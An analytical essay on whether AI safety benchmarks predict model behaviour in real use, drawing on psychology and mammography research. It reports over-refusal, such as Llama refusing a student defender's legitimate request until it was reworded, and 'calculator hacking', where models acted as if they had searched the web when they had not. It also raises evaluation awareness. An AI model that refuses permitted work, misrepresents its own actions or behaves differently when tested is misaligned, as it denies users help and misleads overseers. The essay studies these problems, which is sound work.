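# Ecological validity of AI safety evaluations: naturalistic versus synthetic prompts

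## What safety tests measure and what it means for them to predict real use

Developers and outside researchers test large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see whether they help with requests that could do harm or refuse requests that are harmless. Most of these tests use prompts (the messages a model receives) written for the test. People who use the models at work write their own prompts, often in a hurry, and leave out much of the context. The ecological validity of a safety test is how well its results predict what a model will do in settings like these. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have argued over its meaning for decades.

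*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a collection of short test questions, uses killing a Python process, which means stopping a running program written in Python, as an example of something harmless that sounds violent. A systems administrator who has just found an intruder on a server might ask for the same thing by writing "python thing on web02 respawns every time i kill it, prob the attackers shell, how do i get rid of it for good". Both requests are for help stopping a program, but the administrator's message mentions an attacker and a shell (a program for giving a computer commands), and the word "shell" also appears in requests for help with break-ins. If a model answers the test question, does that predict that it will answer the administrator?

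Small changes in wording can change whether a model refuses a request. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied requests from students defending computer networks in an American competition. One student wanted a program that would scan every web application on the network and "try default creds every five seconds, to train our cyber athletes". Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, refused. The researchers then had the request reworded to replace "creds" with "credentials", call the competition try-out a "challenge" and remove the mention of athletes. Llama then explained how to build the program. Campbell and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it is evidence that such reversals happen, but not of how often.

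### From responses to a score

A refusal is a response that declines the request, in whole or in part. Röttger and colleagues sorted responses by hand under three labels. Full compliance covers any direct attempt at an answer, however inaccurate. Full refusal includes responses that only suggest doing something else. Partial refusal is a mixture, such as a warning that killing time at the airport is unsafe, followed by tips for doing it. Counting partial refusals as refusals can change a score considerably. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%, so its refusal rate was 38% without partial refusals and about 60% with them.

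Over-refusal is refusing a legitimate request, and harmful compliance is giving help that the model's rules say it should not give. Measuring only one makes little sense, because a model could eliminate harmful compliance by refusing everything, or over-refusal by answering everything. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models and found that those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

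A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts plus a procedure for labelling the responses and adding up the labels. For refusals the result is usually a percentage. Harmful compliance is harder to score, because a model can decline to refuse and still produce nothing of use. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, therefore used this formula for each response:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

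Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. Any refusal scores 0. A response that does not refuse and gets 0.75 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.625.

Human raters are the standard source of these ratings, but they are slow and expensive. The cheapest substitute is a search for stock refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that". An LLM judge falls between the two in cost. It is a language model that receives the prompt, the response and written instructions, and returns a label or a rating. Souly and colleagues compared several methods with the median rating of five people on 1,361 responses. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, phrase search differed from the human rating by 0.58 on average, and their own LLM judge differed by about 0.08. Most of the phrase search's error came from counting every non-refusal as a success for the attacker.

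Phrase search can do much better on the narrower question of whether a model refused. Cui and colleagues found that it came within 2.4% of an LLM judge for one model and 1.2% for another. But when Campbell and colleagues checked their phrase search on 200 responses, it flagged 50% as refusals, while the majority of human annotators flagged 35%. I would not compare refusal rates from two studies without first checking how each labelled refusals.

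Four benchmarks recur in this literature. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviors, devised using AI companies' usage policies as a guide, and a classifier measures what percentage of attempts to elicit them succeed. StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden prompts, 70% of them new, chosen so that a person could check the answers. XSTest has 250 harmless one-sentence questions that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 dangerous ones for contrast. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that a model produced by rewriting harmful ones. About 1,000 of these form a subset that several leading models refused, and the benchmark also has 600 toxic prompts.

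### Where the prompts come from

These prompts are all synthetic, meaning that a researcher, a paid writer or a model wrote them for a test. A naturalistic prompt is one that a person typed for their own purposes and researchers later took from a log. The competition students' requests are naturalistic in this sense, because the students were trying to defend their machines, not to test a model.

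Test writers have a practical reason not to simply use logs. Cui and colleagues point out that a random draw of natural prompts yields very few refusals, because over-refusal mostly happens near the border between acceptable and unacceptable requests. Testers can instead search production traffic, meaning traffic from the live service, for difficult cases. A selected production prompt is a real user's prompt that testers chose this way because it was hard or had caused a failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such set, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which come from production and had previously led models to misbehave.

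Such prompts blur the contrast between synthetic and real. The wording is authentic, typos and all, but the sample is not. If testers pick 500 messages because a model handled them badly, the failure rate on those 500 mostly reflects the picking. The set is also tied to older models. It is dense where they failed and may be empty where a new model will fail. So there are two separate questions to ask of any test set, who wrote the words and how the prompts got in, and "we used real user prompts" answers only one of them. (Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognize a test, is a further reason why behavior on test prompts might differ.)

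### Ecological validity since Brunswik

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" for the correlation between a cue and the thing it signals. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*, explain it with the example of guessing a stranger's age. The observer cannot see the age itself, only cues such as hair color, skin and posture, each of which correlates with true age to some degree. Ecological validity in Brunswik's sense is therefore a property of the environment, not a measure of how lifelike an experiment is.

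Brunswik complained that laboratories distorted these correlations. In the rat experiments of the period, food might always be on the right, which made direction a perfect cue. Outside the laboratory, most cues are only partly reliable.

Safety tests can distort cues in the same way. A word like "kill" or "exploit" can be a cue to harmful intent. XSTest matches harmless questions with dangerous ones that use much the same vocabulary, so within the test such a word is weak evidence of intent. The same word is probably a moderately valid cue in messages from the general public and a much less valid one in messages from security defenders. A model that relies on such words could perform quite differently in each setting.

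Brunswik's remedy was representative design, a separate idea from ecological validity. Researchers, on this view, should sample situations from the setting they want to draw conclusions about, just as they sample people. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) describes the usual practice as a "double standard". Psychologists would have up to several hundred people judge the character of the same one person, then draw conclusions about how well people judge others in general. A benchmark that compares dozens of models on prompts that weren't sampled from a defined population has a similar imbalance.

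According to Hammond, experimenters had two replies. The first was that nobody can sample situations. Hammond thought technology would solve this problem, since a researcher could already replay radar recordings to weather forecasters and study their judgments on real cases. Hammond saw an impasse over the second reply, which was that experimenters only want to test a hypothesis and have no interest in generalizing to conditions outside the experiment.

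Most people now use "ecological validity" to mean, roughly, the generalization of experimental findings to the world outside the laboratory. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits Martin Orne with adapting the term to this use. Kihlstrom accepts both this sense and the original one, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also accepts the change, because ideas evolve, but warns that researchers treat the term as a checkbox for their own work and use it to attack other people's.

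*The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) raises a more serious objection. It argues that "ecological validity" in its modern sense means little until a researcher names the target setting, because nobody can sample from "the real world" or state its boundaries. It recommends studying attention in specific settings, such as while people bake a cake, sit in a waiting room or visit a garage sale, and then finding out what these have in common.

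Ecological validity can be usefully defined as how well results on test prompts predict behavior in a specified setting of use. The same benchmark can have high validity for homework help and low validity for responding to a break-in. Prompts that look artificial can still predict well, so validity should be measured rather than judged by how realistic the prompts look.

Some psychologists think the concern with ecological validity is harmful. Banaji (1989) warned that an obsession with ecologically valid methods could compromise genuine accomplishments, and illustrated this with a mock history of an "everyday chemistry movement" devoted to rising dough and curdling sauces. The warning is persuasive when the aim is to find a mechanism. A contrived pair of prompts that differ in one word may be the best way to learn whether that word triggers refusals. The warning is much less persuasive when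 someone uses a benchmark percentage to estimate what nurses or security staff will experience, because that estimate is already a claim about a particular setting.

### Four things a test might predict

A safety test can predict real use in several senses, and it can succeed in one and fail in another. The most demanding is predicting the rate of a behavior, such as how many times it will occur per 100,000 replies. A developer about to release a model may care more about direction, meaning whether the new model will be better or worse than the old one. A hospital choosing between products needs a ranking. Everyone would also like to learn of failures that nobody had thought to list.

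Williams and colleagues give an example of a forecast that came close to the actual rate of a behavior but got the direction of change wrong. Their method, deployment simulation, replays real conversations with a new model writing the next reply, to forecast its behavior after release. For sexual content that OpenAI's rules disallow, they forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce 92.1 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 110.2. The simulation predicted a fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate rose.

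Challenging Prompts show the reverse pattern because they matched the direction of change in production but not the rate. On those prompts, harassment fell from 29.4% for GPT-5.1 to 19.0% for GPT-5.2. Harassment also fell in production, but the rates there were well under 0.1%.

A test can also rank models correctly while getting their failure rates wrong, for example by tripling every model's rate. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of chat logs from 2023 and 2024, the results correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to choose a model on. Cui and colleagues found that the order of models within a family was mostly the same on their full set and their hard subset. Both sets are synthetic, so this doesn't show whether users would see the same order.

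A benchmark with fixed categories can't count failures its designers didn't include. With GPT-5.1, for example, OpenAI's models began using the web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking", and found in retrospect that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. But when they used the same method to forecast its rate for GPT-5.4, they badly underestimated it, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual figure was 35.2.

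### Factor errors, denominators and zeros

That last error is better expressed as a ratio than as a difference. The factor error is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller, so it is 2 whether a test predicts 10 or 40 cases per 100,000 when users meet 20. For calculator hacking, with rates of 1.7 and 35.2 per 100,000, the factor error is about 21, while the difference is about three hundredths of a percentage point and looks negligible.

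The measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, though underestimating a harm is usually worse. It also doesn't work when one of the rates is zero. Williams and colleagues avoid zero rates by adding 0.5 to every count and 1 to the sample size.

A failure rate also depends on its denominator. For GPT-5.2, harassment appeared in 19.0% of responses to Challenging Prompts and in 56 of every 100,000 replies in production. The first figure is about 340 times the second, but they are compatible because the first is a rate per risky prompt and the second is a rate per reply of any kind. A rate per conversation would be different again, since a long conversation contains many replies, any of which could fail.

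Estimating how often a model fails across all prompts from how often it fails on risky ones requires knowing how common the risky ones are. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of borderline requests and hardly any others. If one message in 1,000 is borderline, as might be true on a general chat service, the model wrongly refuses about one message in 10,000. On a security team where a third of the messages are borderline, the same model, with the same benchmark score, wrongly refuses about one in 30.

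Finally, a test that finds no failures doesn't rule them out. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a failure has probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible, at the 95% level, with seeing no failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is close to 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, works well for n above 30.

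Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, those records were compatible with a true risk of anywhere from 4 to 120 in 1,000.

By the same rule, no failures in 250 prompts gives an upper bound of 1.2%, and no failures in a million conversations gives 3 per million. Williams and colleagues give a one-in-10-million catastrophe as an example of what a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss, and the second bound is still 30 times that rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate p, a tester needs about 3/p samples. For harassment at 56 per 100,000, that means about 5,400 replies drawn at random, which largely explains why people write difficult prompts instead.

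But the bound holds only for the population sampled. A clean result on 250 messages drawn at random from a hospital's log would support a 1.2% ceiling on the failure rate at that hospital, at least while its staff kept asking similar things. If researchers write the 250 questions themselves, the questions are not a sample from any population of users, so a clean result sets no statistical ceiling on the failure rate that users will see.

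## How well laboratory results on people have predicted behavior in the field

Psychologists have rarely sampled situations the way Brunswik wanted, so they have had to check afterwards whether laboratory findings hold elsewhere. One way is to find meta-analyses (which pool many studies of one topic) that report laboratory and field results separately. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, found 38 such pairs in 21 meta-analyses, on topics such as aggression, leadership and memory. The laboratory and field effects correlated at 0.73. They concluded that laboratory research had generally produced findings that were true and not trivial.

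Only some of the individual pairs of laboratory and field effects match well. Anderson and colleagues expressed each effect as the difference between two groups, in standard deviations. Harder goals improved people's performance by 0.62 in the laboratory and 0.44 in the field, which is reasonably close. Flattery and similar tactics improved the evaluations people received by 0.38 in university experiments but worsened them by 0.07 in the field. Women helped others more than men did in laboratory studies (by 0.18), while men helped more in field studies (by 0.27).

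Anderson and colleagues also pointed out two features of their method that favored agreement. Averaging over many studies smooths out the quirks of each one, and topics with enough studies for a meta-analysis tend to be the successful ones. A safety benchmark is more like a single study than an average of dozens, so it would probably predict behavior in the field less well than the correlation of 0.73 suggests.

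Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the comparison with 217 pairs of laboratory and field effects from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was 0.64, but excluding one extreme pair raised it to 0.71, almost the same as before. The correlation depended heavily on effects from industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work, and fell to 0.55 without them.

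| Effects compared | Pairs | Lab–field correlation | Changed sign in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Workplace psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small laboratory effects | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium laboratory effects | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large laboratory effects | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |

Mitchell measured effects as correlations and counted those up to 0.20 as small and those above 0.40 as large. An effect changed sign if it was positive in the laboratory and negative in the field, or the reverse.

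Social psychologists had studied more small effects, but this explains only part of their poorer record. Even among small effects, the workplace results carried over better (0.53 against 0.30). In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggested that this is because workplace researchers often try to recreate field conditions in the laboratory, while social psychologists try to produce the same thoughts and feelings with different materials. If this is right, it favors test prompts that copy the details of real work, but Mitchell's data can't separate this explanation from others, such as differences in the topics studied.

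### Why a high correlation doesn't vouch for a single result

A correlation across many effects measures whether the larger laboratory effects tend to be the larger field effects. It would be 1 even if every field effect were exactly half the size of its laboratory counterpart. Including both powerful and negligible effects also raises the correlation, since even a crude experiment can tell them apart.

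For anyone relying on a single result, the spread of the differences is more informative than their average. In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects differed by only 0.01 on average, but the standard deviation of the differences was 0.18, about as large as the average effect of 0.17. So when an experiment finds an effect of typical size, the field effect could easily be anywhere from zero to twice as large.

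People still read the overall figure as an endorsement of laboratory results in general. Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) criticizes a textbook for citing Mitchell's paper as evidence that field effects have mirrored laboratory effects in many areas, even though social psychology had most of the reversals. By contrast, the essay *Do effect sizes in psychology laboratory experiments mean anything in reality* contends that laboratory effect sizes do not reliably predict real-world ones. That seems too strong for workplace psychology, where laboratory and field effects had a correlation of 0.89. Mitchell advised judging external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting".

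The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Suppose a benchmark's refusal rates correlate at 0.7 with refusal rates in a hospital, across 30 models. If one model's refusal rate is 40 points higher than another's on the benchmark, it would probably be higher in the hospital too. A two-point gap, like one of Mitchell's small effects, could easily reverse.

### The same radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

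Mitchell's pairs mostly compare different people doing different tasks, so many things could explain a mismatch. Breast screening allows a tighter comparison, because the same specialist can read the same images in both settings. Readers examine mammograms and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom they recall, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they don't.

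Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms in a laboratory. Each radiologist read some images they had already read in the clinic and a common set that none of the nine had seen there. Both sets contained more abnormal cases than ordinary screening does. The researchers then compared the laboratory recommendations with the original clinical ones.

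On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory. They also differed less from one another in the clinic, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a laboratory test to rank people. However, a later study noted that they had computer-aided diagnosis available in the clinic but not in the laboratory.

That later study, by Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, tried to remove such differences. Ten expert readers in New South Wales each received 200 examinations that they had reported on in the previous five years. Each set was meant to contain 160 women whom the reader had correctly cleared, 20 false alarms, 10 cancers the reader had caught and 10 the reader had missed. Five readers hadn't missed enough cancers, so the researchers added normal cases to complete their sets. Some of the rereading took place in the readers'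 own clinics and some in a laboratory with the same kind of workstation. Five of the ten readers had the women's earlier mammograms for comparison, as they would in practice.

Soh and colleagues measured agreement between the original reports and the test readings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two comparisons with earlier images, and 0.69 without them. To see how much a reader's own judgments vary, the researchers had five more experts read one set twice under identical conditions, and agreement between their first and second readings was 0.77.

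These values of W overstate the agreement, because with only two readings to compare, unrelated readings give a W of about 0.5. W is roughly (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the ordinary rank correlation, so a W of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and 0.69 to about 0.38. But the 0.77 for identical conditions corresponds to only 0.54. Much of the disagreement between clinic and test would probably have arisen even if the readers had repeated the test, so not all of it should be attributed to the artificial setting.

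The readers in this study tended to do better on the test than they had in the clinic, though the improvement was significant for only a few of them. Gur and colleagues found the opposite. Soh and colleagues suggested several reasons for the improvement. Australian standards encourage readers to keep recall rates low in the clinic, and the test imposed no such limit. The readers may also have gained experience since their original reports, or reacted to being under scrutiny or to seeing so many abnormal cases.

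The choice of cases could be another reason. In each set, the reader had previously missed up to half the cancers. Some misses are lapses, so a second look would catch a few of them even if the setting made no difference. Readers could also miss cancers they had caught the first time, but since they normally catch most cancers, the net effect should be an apparent improvement. The results from the five experts who read one set twice fit this explanation. Their cases had not been chosen based on their own mistakes, and their median sensitivity was 70% both times.

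Production prompts have the same problem when testers select them because a model failed on them once. If the model's answers vary from one run to the next, it will probably fail on fewer of those prompts the second time. A new model that does better on the set than the old one originally did may therefore be no safer. A fairer comparison would run both models afresh.

### Whether good test-takers are good in practice

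Developers often use benchmarks to rank models. The equivalent question in radiology is whether the radiologists who do best on a test also do best in practice, even if test scores are too high or too low overall. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, compared the test scores of 83 American radiologists with their records from ordinary screening. Each radiologist read one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them later read a fifth set.

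Across all the sets, the rank correlation between test and practice was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Sets with 30 cancers predicted almost nothing, but sets with 15 cancers, more of them hard to see, gave correlations of 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity. Miglioretti and colleagues could explain why difficult cases helped, since everyone catches the obvious ones, but were less sure why having fewer cancers did. Even in those sets, about 14% of cases were cancers, compared with roughly half a percent in the screening records.

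The radiologists also scored much lower on the test sets than in practice, with an average sensitivity of 69% compared with 87%, and a specificity of 74% compared with 91%. The comparison is loose because the test scores used an expert panel's judgment as the standard. But when the test images were originally read in the clinic, sensitivity was almost the same as on the test, and specificity was lower. The low test scores therefore seem to come mainly from harder images rather than from worse reading under test conditions.

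A weak correlation can also result from noise in the field data. Miglioretti and colleagues estimated each radiologist's sensitivity in practice from an average of only 26 cancers. With so few cases, a radiologist whose true sensitivity is 87% will often score seven points higher or lower by chance. Even a perfect test would not reliably match rankings based on such noisy data. Any attempt to validate a safety benchmark against rare failures in real use will have the same problem.

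*Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2015) compared 20 radiologists' results on 60 test mammograms with two years of their clinical records. Several measures related to finding cancers correlated at about 0.5, but specificity on the test did not predict clinical performance. *The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set* (2020) covered 452 readers in England's national screening program and found correlations of 0.18 for the rate of finding cancers, 0.15 for the recall rate and 0.26 for the share of recalls that turned out to be cancer.

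A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation between readers, so the English test is a poor predictor of any particular reader's performance. It was still somewhat useful for finding readers who might need help. The 56 readers the test had flagged as unusually poor found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in practice, and the others found 7.9. A benchmark could likewise help identify models that deserve a closer look, even if it is too weak to choose between two ordinary ones.

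### Changed base rates and decisions without consequences

In the English study, the readers recalled 37% of the test cases and 5% of the women they screened in practice. Much of this gap arose because the test contained many more cancers, but people also seem to look differently when cancer is common. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an experiment by Evans and colleagues, who inserted extra cases into ordinary clinical work slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of the total. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers, while readers missed 12% of the same ones in a test set where half the cases were cancers. Miglioretti and colleagues note that the setting changed along with the base rate, so it is hard to be certain that the base rate caused the difference.

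Readers may also behave differently in a test because their mistakes don't affect patients. In the clinic, recalling a healthy woman causes worry and further tests, and missing a cancer may deprive a woman of early treatment. The English researchers thought this difference could be why recall rates had the weakest correlation of the three measures.

Security researchers have tested the effect of personal stakes more directly. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Stuart Schechter, Rachna Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary online banking tasks. Some participants played a role, while others used their own accounts and passwords. The researchers showed them increasingly strong signs that the connection was unsafe, ending with a warning page in place of the login page, and recorded who still entered a password.

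The role-players behaved significantly less securely than the people using their own passwords, so a study with only role-players would have made bank customers look more careless than they were. But such a study would have correctly found that customers ignored the browser's signs of an encrypted connection, because no one in either group withheld a password when the researchers removed those signs.

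### When participants guess what a study is about

People who know they are in an experiment may try to work out its purpose and act accordingly. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) called the cues that reveal the purpose "demand characteristics". They can include the instructions, the equipment, the experimenter's manner and whatever participants have heard about the study beforehand.

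Orne tested whether the preliminaries to a sensory deprivation experiment could produce its reported effects without any deprivation. Researchers at the time were reporting disturbed thinking and perception in people who spent hours with almost nothing to see, hear or feel. In Orne's experiment, ten people went through a careful medical screening, were repeatedly assured that the procedure was safe and signed a liability release. They then sat in a well-lit room with a comfortable chair, food, water and some optional arithmetic. Other participants sat in the same conditions but believed they were only a control group. The people who had gone through the alarming preliminaries showed more of the supposed effects of deprivation.

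Orne looked back on this work in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1979) and described the participant as active rather than passive, with a view of the whole situation that could profoundly affect behavior. Demand characteristics don't always push people toward the expected result, because a participant has to notice the cues, interpret them correctly and want to go along with them. Someone who guesses wrong or dislikes the experimenter may do something else.

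This makes realism harder to achieve than it sounds. Lifelike materials are not enough if participants can tell what the researchers want to know from the invitation, the consent form or the order of the questions. A very artificial task could avoid the problem if participants cannot tell which answer the experimenter hopes for.

### Mook's defense of artificial experiments

Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) argues that many experiments don't need to resemble ordinary life. An experimenter may want to know whether something can happen, not whether it typically does. If a theory predicts what should happen in the laboratory, the laboratory is the right place to test it. An effect that appears even under unnatural conditions that ought to prevent it must be powerful. Researchers also sometimes want to create conditions that don't exist anywhere else.

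Anderson and colleagues illustrate the value of this approach with a 1968 experiment in which two researchers had people study lists of words with their heads inside an oddly shaped box full of flashing colored lights. People remembered the words better when they were tested where they had learned them, whether inside the box or outside it. Nobody studies like this, so the size of the effect was of no practical interest, but the result supported the general idea that memory depends on surroundings. Later researchers found the same pattern in scuba divers, who remembered words learned underwater better when they were underwater again.

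By Mook's reasoning, one contrived prompt is enough to show that a model can give dangerous help, even if users are unlikely to type it. Contrived prompts can't show how often users would get such help, because they are not a sample of users' requests. A failed attempt also doesn't prove that a behavior can't happen, since another prompt might have worked.

Mitchell accepts Mook's point about testing theories, but notes that an organization deciding whether to adopt a program also needs to know whether the effect will go in the same direction in its own setting and be large enough to justify the cost. A hospital choosing a chat assistant needs the same information.

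### Which lessons apply to language models

The problem of sampling situations applies to models whether or not they resemble people. Tests of models also need a repeat-reading baseline, because many models give different answers to the same prompt on different runs.

Base rates can affect people and models differently. A radiologist who has just seen five cancers may start to expect a sixth. A model that answers each benchmark question in a new conversation has no memory of the previous ones, so filling a benchmark with harmful requests can't make it more likely to treat later requests as harmful. But the mix of harmful and harmless requests in its training could have a similar effect, by teaching it how often a word like "exploit" appears in a harmful request. Earlier messages in a long conversation can also change how a model interprets later ones. An administrator who has spent an hour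 pasting in evidence of a break-in could get a different answer from one who asks the same question at the start of a conversation.

A model could also infer the purpose of a test, even without the wish to please that Orne's participants may have had. It would only need to have learned that certain kinds of prompts tend to be tests, and to answer them differently. The human results suggest that this possibility is worth studying, but only experiments on models can show whether it happens.

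Some explanations from the human studies depend on motives or bodies that models don't obviously have. A model doesn't get tired by the 500th question, have money to lose, or face a lawsuit over a missed cancer. Its developer might face a lawsuit over a bad answer and train the model to be cautious as a result, but that caution would be present in both tests and use, so it wouldn't by itself make the model behave differently in the two.

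Users' fatigue and fear still affect the model through what they type. A nurse at the end of a night shift may leave out the patient's age, the dose already given and the reason for asking, all of which a test writer with more time would probably include.

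## What time pressure does to requests and to the answers they get

No study appears to have put practitioners under varying time pressure and measured how their prompts change and how often a model refuses them. The available evidence comes from separate research on how people search when they are hurried, how models react to reworded messages, and how people use AI advice under time pressure. Each of these makes it more plausible that busy users get different refusals from those a benchmark records.

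### Searching and writing against the clock

Crescenzi, Kelly and Azzopardi (2015), in *Time Pressure and System Delays in Information Search*, studied 43 people at an American university who had to find 8 to 12 news articles on each of four topics, such as piracy. Just before the search began, half of them saw an unexpected message limiting them to five minutes per topic, about half the time people had taken in an earlier study. The others had no limit.

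| | No limit | Five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per minute | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| Articles opened per query | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Seconds spent on each article | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| Seconds on results pages per query | 62 | 35 |
| Tasks in which people found enough articles | 96% | 84% |

Crescenzi and colleagues found that the group under time pressure queried faster and looked less carefully at the results. They did not report whether the queries also became shorter.

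Other studies found less consistent effects. In a contest for expert library searchers, described in *Search Strategies of Library Search Experts* (2012), time pressure had no significant effect, and some contestants did better than in the preliminary round. But with only ten contestants, the contest could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review, describes an experiment in which people choosing software to buy paid less attention to details when short of time. Pressure doesn't always make people careless, though, since their searches were best when they were hurried and also had to write down their reasons.

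Search queries are a loose guide to chatbot prompts, since people don't have to show that a search is legitimate to get results. The nearest evidence on prompts comes from *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), in which people who entered a short prompt had to hold down a button before submitting it. About half (51%) wrote more, and 27% added at least 50 words. Another 46% didn't change their prompts, and one said that holding the button took "far less time and effort" than writing.

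The length of a prompt depends partly on how much time and effort typing takes compared with the alternative. A deadline makes that time matter more and probably shortens many prompts, though not those of people who always write briefly. It could also lengthen some, because pasting in 200 lines of a server log is quicker than summarizing them. If people treat chatbots as they treat search engines, they may send several incomplete messages in quick succession, adding context only when a reply disappoints them. A benchmark of complete, single-message requests would not capture this behavior.

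### The same patient in different words

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes in form affect the answer. They used 61 questions from cancer patients, with GPT-4-generated summaries, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine altered versions of each and gave them to four models, including GPT-4. A language model then labelled whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get something like a test or referral.

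Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the rate of change they saw when they reran the original, to allow for ordinary variation between runs. The table gives the extra changes in advice, in percentage points, for the six alterations that didn't involve gender or spacing.

| Alteration | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
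| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

None of the versions was specifically urgent, though exclamation marks and capitals come closest. I would put more weight on the results for typos and capitals than on the larger effects of tone. Simple text-replacement rules produced the typos and capitals, but a small language model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages in colorful or uncertain language and may have changed some of the medical content. The tone rewrites were also up to 15% longer than the originals, whereas a hurried user would probably write less.

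*Sense and Sensitivity*, a follow-up by Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), added judgments from ten physicians for comparison, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. On the original messages, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell 10 points when the language became colorful. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, lost 16 points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, had the lowest accuracy on the original messages but never lost more than 4 points. A model's accuracy on tidy messages was therefore a poor guide to how well it would handle untidy ones.

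Rewording might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. The five models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but a small change was almost inevitable because the cases were chosen for the consistency of physicians' recommendations. The results are therefore good evidence that the models were unstable but weak evidence that people are more stable.

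In the 2025 study, rewording mostly pushed the models toward recommending less care. In the 2026 study, the models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and rewording often made this worse. The studies used different models and cases, so it is hard to say why the results differ, but they show that a messy prompt does not always make a model more cautious. Newer models may also be less sensitive to wording than the ones in these studies.

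Leaving information out of a request also affects the answer. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku became less accurate when patient details were incomplete, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was particularly affected by a missing medical history.

All these studies measured advice or accuracy, not refusal. There appears to be no controlled test of whether urgency, brevity or missing context makes a model more likely to refuse. The reworded request from the cyber defense competition reversed a refusal, but it differed from the original in several ways.

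### A request stripped down during an incident

An invented example shows what such a test would have to separate. Suppose a security analyst at a hospital discovers a break-in at two in the morning. With time to spare, the analyst might write:

"I'm on the security team at a hospital. Tonight someone broke into one of our Windows file servers with a stolen account, and we've taken it off the network. Which passwords could they have copied from its memory? We need to reset them. How do I check?"

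As the night gets busier, the message shrinks.

| What the analyst types | Cue to legitimate purpose that has gone |
|---|---|
| "Someone broke into one of our Windows file servers with a stolen account. Which passwords could they have copied from memory? We need to reset them. How do I check?" | The writer's job, and the fact that the team has already contained the break-in |
| "Which passwords can someone copy from memory on our Windows server? Need to reset them. How do I check?" | The attacker, as someone other than the writer |
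| "how do you copy passwords from memory on our windows server" | The defensive aim |
| "how to dump creds from memory win server" | Any sign that the writer has a right to the machine |

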